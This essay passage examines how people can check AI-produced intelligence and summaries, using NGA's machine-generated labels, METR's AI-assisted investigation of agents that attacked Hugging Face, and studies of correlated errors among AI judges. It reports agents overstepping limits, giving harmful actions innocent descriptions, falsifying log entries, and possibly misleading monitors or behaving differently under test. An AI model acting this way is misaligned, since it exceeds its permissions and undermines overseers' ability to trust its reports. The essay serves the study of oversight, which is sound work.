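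The software produces "millions" of detections a day, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). If there are two million, checking each for ten seconds would occupy more than 900 analysts for six hours a day. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 111,000 analysts, roughly seven times NGA's staff. Most detections are presumably routine, but people can't look at them all, so NGA uses AI to sift them too.

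In June 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was circulating finished products with a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said that no human hands had touched these products, and that their readers included military commanders, the defence secretary and the president. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*, he thought NGA was the first American intelligence agency to use such a label routinely.

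Whitworth said the label also contains a matrix that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. The difference matters because a product that an analyst wrote and a program emailed has had a human check, while one that a program wrote has not. Software fills in the label from information in the product. NGA would not release a picture of the label or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell how clearly it makes this distinction.

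NGA says it has several checks on its AI. By May 2025 it had accredited two AI models under a pilot scheme, but accreditation assesses a model, not the individual products it later generates. Maven, the targeting system that NGA partly runs, displays a confidence level to the person who authorises an attack. Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check a model used in targeting, warning and navigation safety. Bredenkamp said in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) that people stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". This implies that other decisions can go ahead without them, and she did not say who determines which decisions matter most.

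The public evidence that these checks work is thin. NGA says Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures on that page. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said an automated system that helps staff categorise 1,100 maritime messages a day had cut data-entry errors by 35 percent. That figure is relative to the old method and doesn't measure whether the messages themselves are accurate.

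The label is still useful because readers who see it know not to assume that an analyst has looked at the product. Whitworth wanted readers to be able to assess the product and ask more questions. But this moves the checking from the agency to a commander or a president, who has far less time and probably can't interpret a satellite image. The label will also become less useful as more products carry it. Readers can use it to pick out which product to query if one in 20 is machine-generated, but it hardly narrows the choice if 19 in 20 are.

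### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

Summaries can go wrong by inventing a fact, by stretching a claim beyond its evidence, or by leaving out something important. Suppose a 40-page medical report describes a trial in which a drug reduced back pain for four weeks in 200 adults under 65, and three of them suffered liver damage. Here are three faulty summaries:

| Summary | Fault | How a reader could find it |
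|---|---|---|
| "In a trial of 2,000 adults under 65, the drug reduced back pain for four weeks, but three suffered liver damage." | Invented fact | Look up the number of patients |
| "The drug relieves pain, though liver damage is possible." | Overgeneralisation | Compare the claim with who took part and for how long |
| "In 200 adults under 65, the drug reduced back pain for four weeks." | Omission | Read the report |

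A reader can check an invented number against the source because the number appears in the summary. An overgeneralisation is harder to spot, since each word may have some basis in the source, but the reader can still compare the claim with the evidence. If an otherwise accurate summary leaves out liver damage that the source reports, every statement in it will pass a check, and the reader cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

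Checking a summary's claims can take much less time than checking for omissions. If a summary makes ten claims and links each to a passage in the report, a reader who spends two minutes on each needs 20 minutes. To look for omissions, the reader has to read the whole report, so the summary saves no time. At 400 words a page and 240 words a minute, reading a report of more than 36 pages takes over an hour.

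This also affects what an "accuracy" figure means. A test that counts how many of a summary's statements are true measures something like precision, and a summary of one true sentence would score 100 percent. To measure omissions, someone must list the important points in the source before seeing the summary, then count how many the summary includes. A buyer given a single accuracy figure by a supplier should ask which of these it measures. Overgeneralisation needs a third count, because a lenient marker could accept "the drug relieves pain" as both true and complete.

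Omissions also add up when one system summarises another's summaries. If each layer keeps 90 percent of the important points it receives, about 73 percent remain after three layers. A senior official who reads only the final summary may not notice that anything is missing.

### How investigators read 1,300 agent transcripts

AI agents now leave records of their work that are too long for people to read. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Two investigators from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a research organisation working with METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

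METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' method. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, which would take one person about 50 years to read at six hours a day. At the speed OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators, software could process that much text in under four minutes.

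The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often directed layers of other agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read themselves. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

The investigators could check their results for some questions that had a definite answer. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times, which the investigators compared with their estimates of when agents had acted.

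Judgements about what the agents had been trying to do were much harder to check, because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and did not always put the most important findings first. The software still passed Simon's test, since it took in far more than it gave out. But three people with six days on site could not properly check that many pages, and METR acknowledges that they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

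The investigators caught some errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent had given a harmful action an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious.

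METR thinks the model tended toward this last fault, because it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Its summaries may therefore have been too charitable, or made the agents seem more impressive than they were. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation were running on the same model that wrote the summaries, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Nobody found a case of it lying in its analysis.

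The record also covered only a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified, so even an accurate summary of those entries would be false.

These are examples of errors that people happened to find, so they don't give an error rate. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. But that researcher would have needed decades, and the investigators considered a similar inquiry completely infeasible without AI in the time available. The results of the AI-assisted inquiry are more useful than no inquiry, but METR says it is less confident in them than in its findings on simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

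### The arithmetic of a second reader

An obvious remedy is to give the same material to a second AI reader. If each reader misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 percent. But some errors are hard for both readers, so their misses tend to coincide. With p for the share that each reader misses and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

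p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The correlation is 0 when one reader's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 when both always miss the same errors. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

| Correlation | Errors both readers miss | Chance the second misses an error the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
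| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Suppose two readers each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first reader misses 100. The second catches 90 of those if the two readers' misses are independent, but only 45 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. An organisation that wrongly assumed independence would expect 10 errors to get through, but 55 would.

A second reader can also add work for people. Suppose a person checks every report that either reader flags, and each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of correct reports. If 1,000 of 10,000 reports are wrong, an independent second reader finds 90 more errors but adds about 430 false alarms, which take about 140 hours to check at 20 minutes each. If only ten of the 10,000 are wrong, it adds about 475 false alarms and finds, on average, less than one more error.

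### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

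Models from the same company shared more errors on both sets. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An organisation that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

Some of this agreement arises because a question has a tempting wrong answer that even unrelated models will choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This correction helps explain why models agree, but it matters less to an office that wants protection from errors, because both models miss the error whatever the reason.

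The formula for a second reader depends on how often models fail on the same items, whether or not they pick the same wrong answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine AI judges that labelled 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors. If two readers each missed 10 percent of errors and their misses had that correlation, about 4.5 percent of errors would get past both. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

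The paper converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation, here 0.39. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Other tests also found that AI models share errors, though to different degrees. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared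 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research by others, so the gap may partly reflect different questions.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, so several weak models could outvote a good one.

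The majority answer was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent. So in about nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes, some model had given the right answer. When the models disagree, it is therefore more useful to ask a person than to take a vote. But 15 models may disagree on a great many questions, including ones the majority got right, and a person would have to check all of them.

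All of these tests asked for a short answer, a label or a number, so they don't show whether two models leave the same facts out of a summary of a long document. In one worrying example, METR's second analysis agent played down a deception that the first had also understated, but both agents used the same model.

A person who reads the source before seeing the AI's answer would probably make mistakes that are more independent of the AI's, and would be less exposed to automation bias.

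### Who checks the AI reader?

The natural objection to having an AI system read reports for people is that somebody has to check its work. If the checker has to read every report again, the system saves people no reading, and if another AI system does the checking, somebody has to check that system too.

People can measure how well an AI system reads without repeating all its work. They can test it on documents whose errors or important points they already know, and check a random sample of its real output. Suppose the system has to find errors in 100,000 reports. Checking them all by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. Writing 300 realistic test cases at an hour each and checking 300 random reports would take 400 hours in total, a little over 1 percent of that. If the system catches the errors in 285 of the 300 test cases, its true catch rate on similar cases is probably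 between 92 and 97 percent.

The amount of checking also stays nearly fixed as volume grows, since a sample of 300 cases is about as informative for ten million reports as for 100,000. This seems to me a good answer to the objection for routine material, although a small sample will miss a very rare disaster.

People still have to supply the right answers, however. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It also underrated more accurate models because it failed to recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. They advise calibrating each pairing of a model and an AI judge against answers known to be correct. An uncalibrated AI checker could lead people to keep a weak AI reader instead of replacing it with a better one.

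Testing an AI reader on planted errors can be misleading if those errors differ from the ones in real reports. Suppose the AI catches 98 percent of wrong dates but only 40 percent of missing warnings. If nine out of ten errors in the test are wrong dates and the rest are missing warnings, it catches about 92 percent overall. If real reports contain equal numbers of each, it catches only 69 percent and misses about four times as many errors as the test suggested. Wrong dates are easy to plant, so a test is likely to contain too many of them. People can estimate the true mix by checking a random sample of real reports, provided they read the whole source and would notice a missing warning.

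In intelligence work, an opponent may try to make real cases differ from the ones used to test a model. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA looks for tiny objects that people are probably trying to hide. A model that finds every tank in a set of ordinary photographs may do much worse against an army that has learned what the model recognises.

A test can also be too easy because the model has already seen the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* repeated its analysis on 414 of its 568 forecasting questions, leaving out those whose answers might have been in the models' training data. The correlations stayed high, but an office that tests an AI reader on published documents could easily overestimate how well it will do on new ones. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is a serious problem if, as METR worries, an AI reader could mislead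 people on purpose.

Finally, the reply depends on each check taking little effort. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well in programming partly because software can verify the result, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Long records take even more work to check. To find out what an analysis agent omitted from a million-token transcript, a person would have to read about 750,000 words, which takes 52 hours. A sample of 300 such transcripts would need nearly 16,000 hours, or 12 people for a year. Linking each claim to its source passage makes it much quicker to check what the agent reported, but a person still has to read the transcript to find what it left out.
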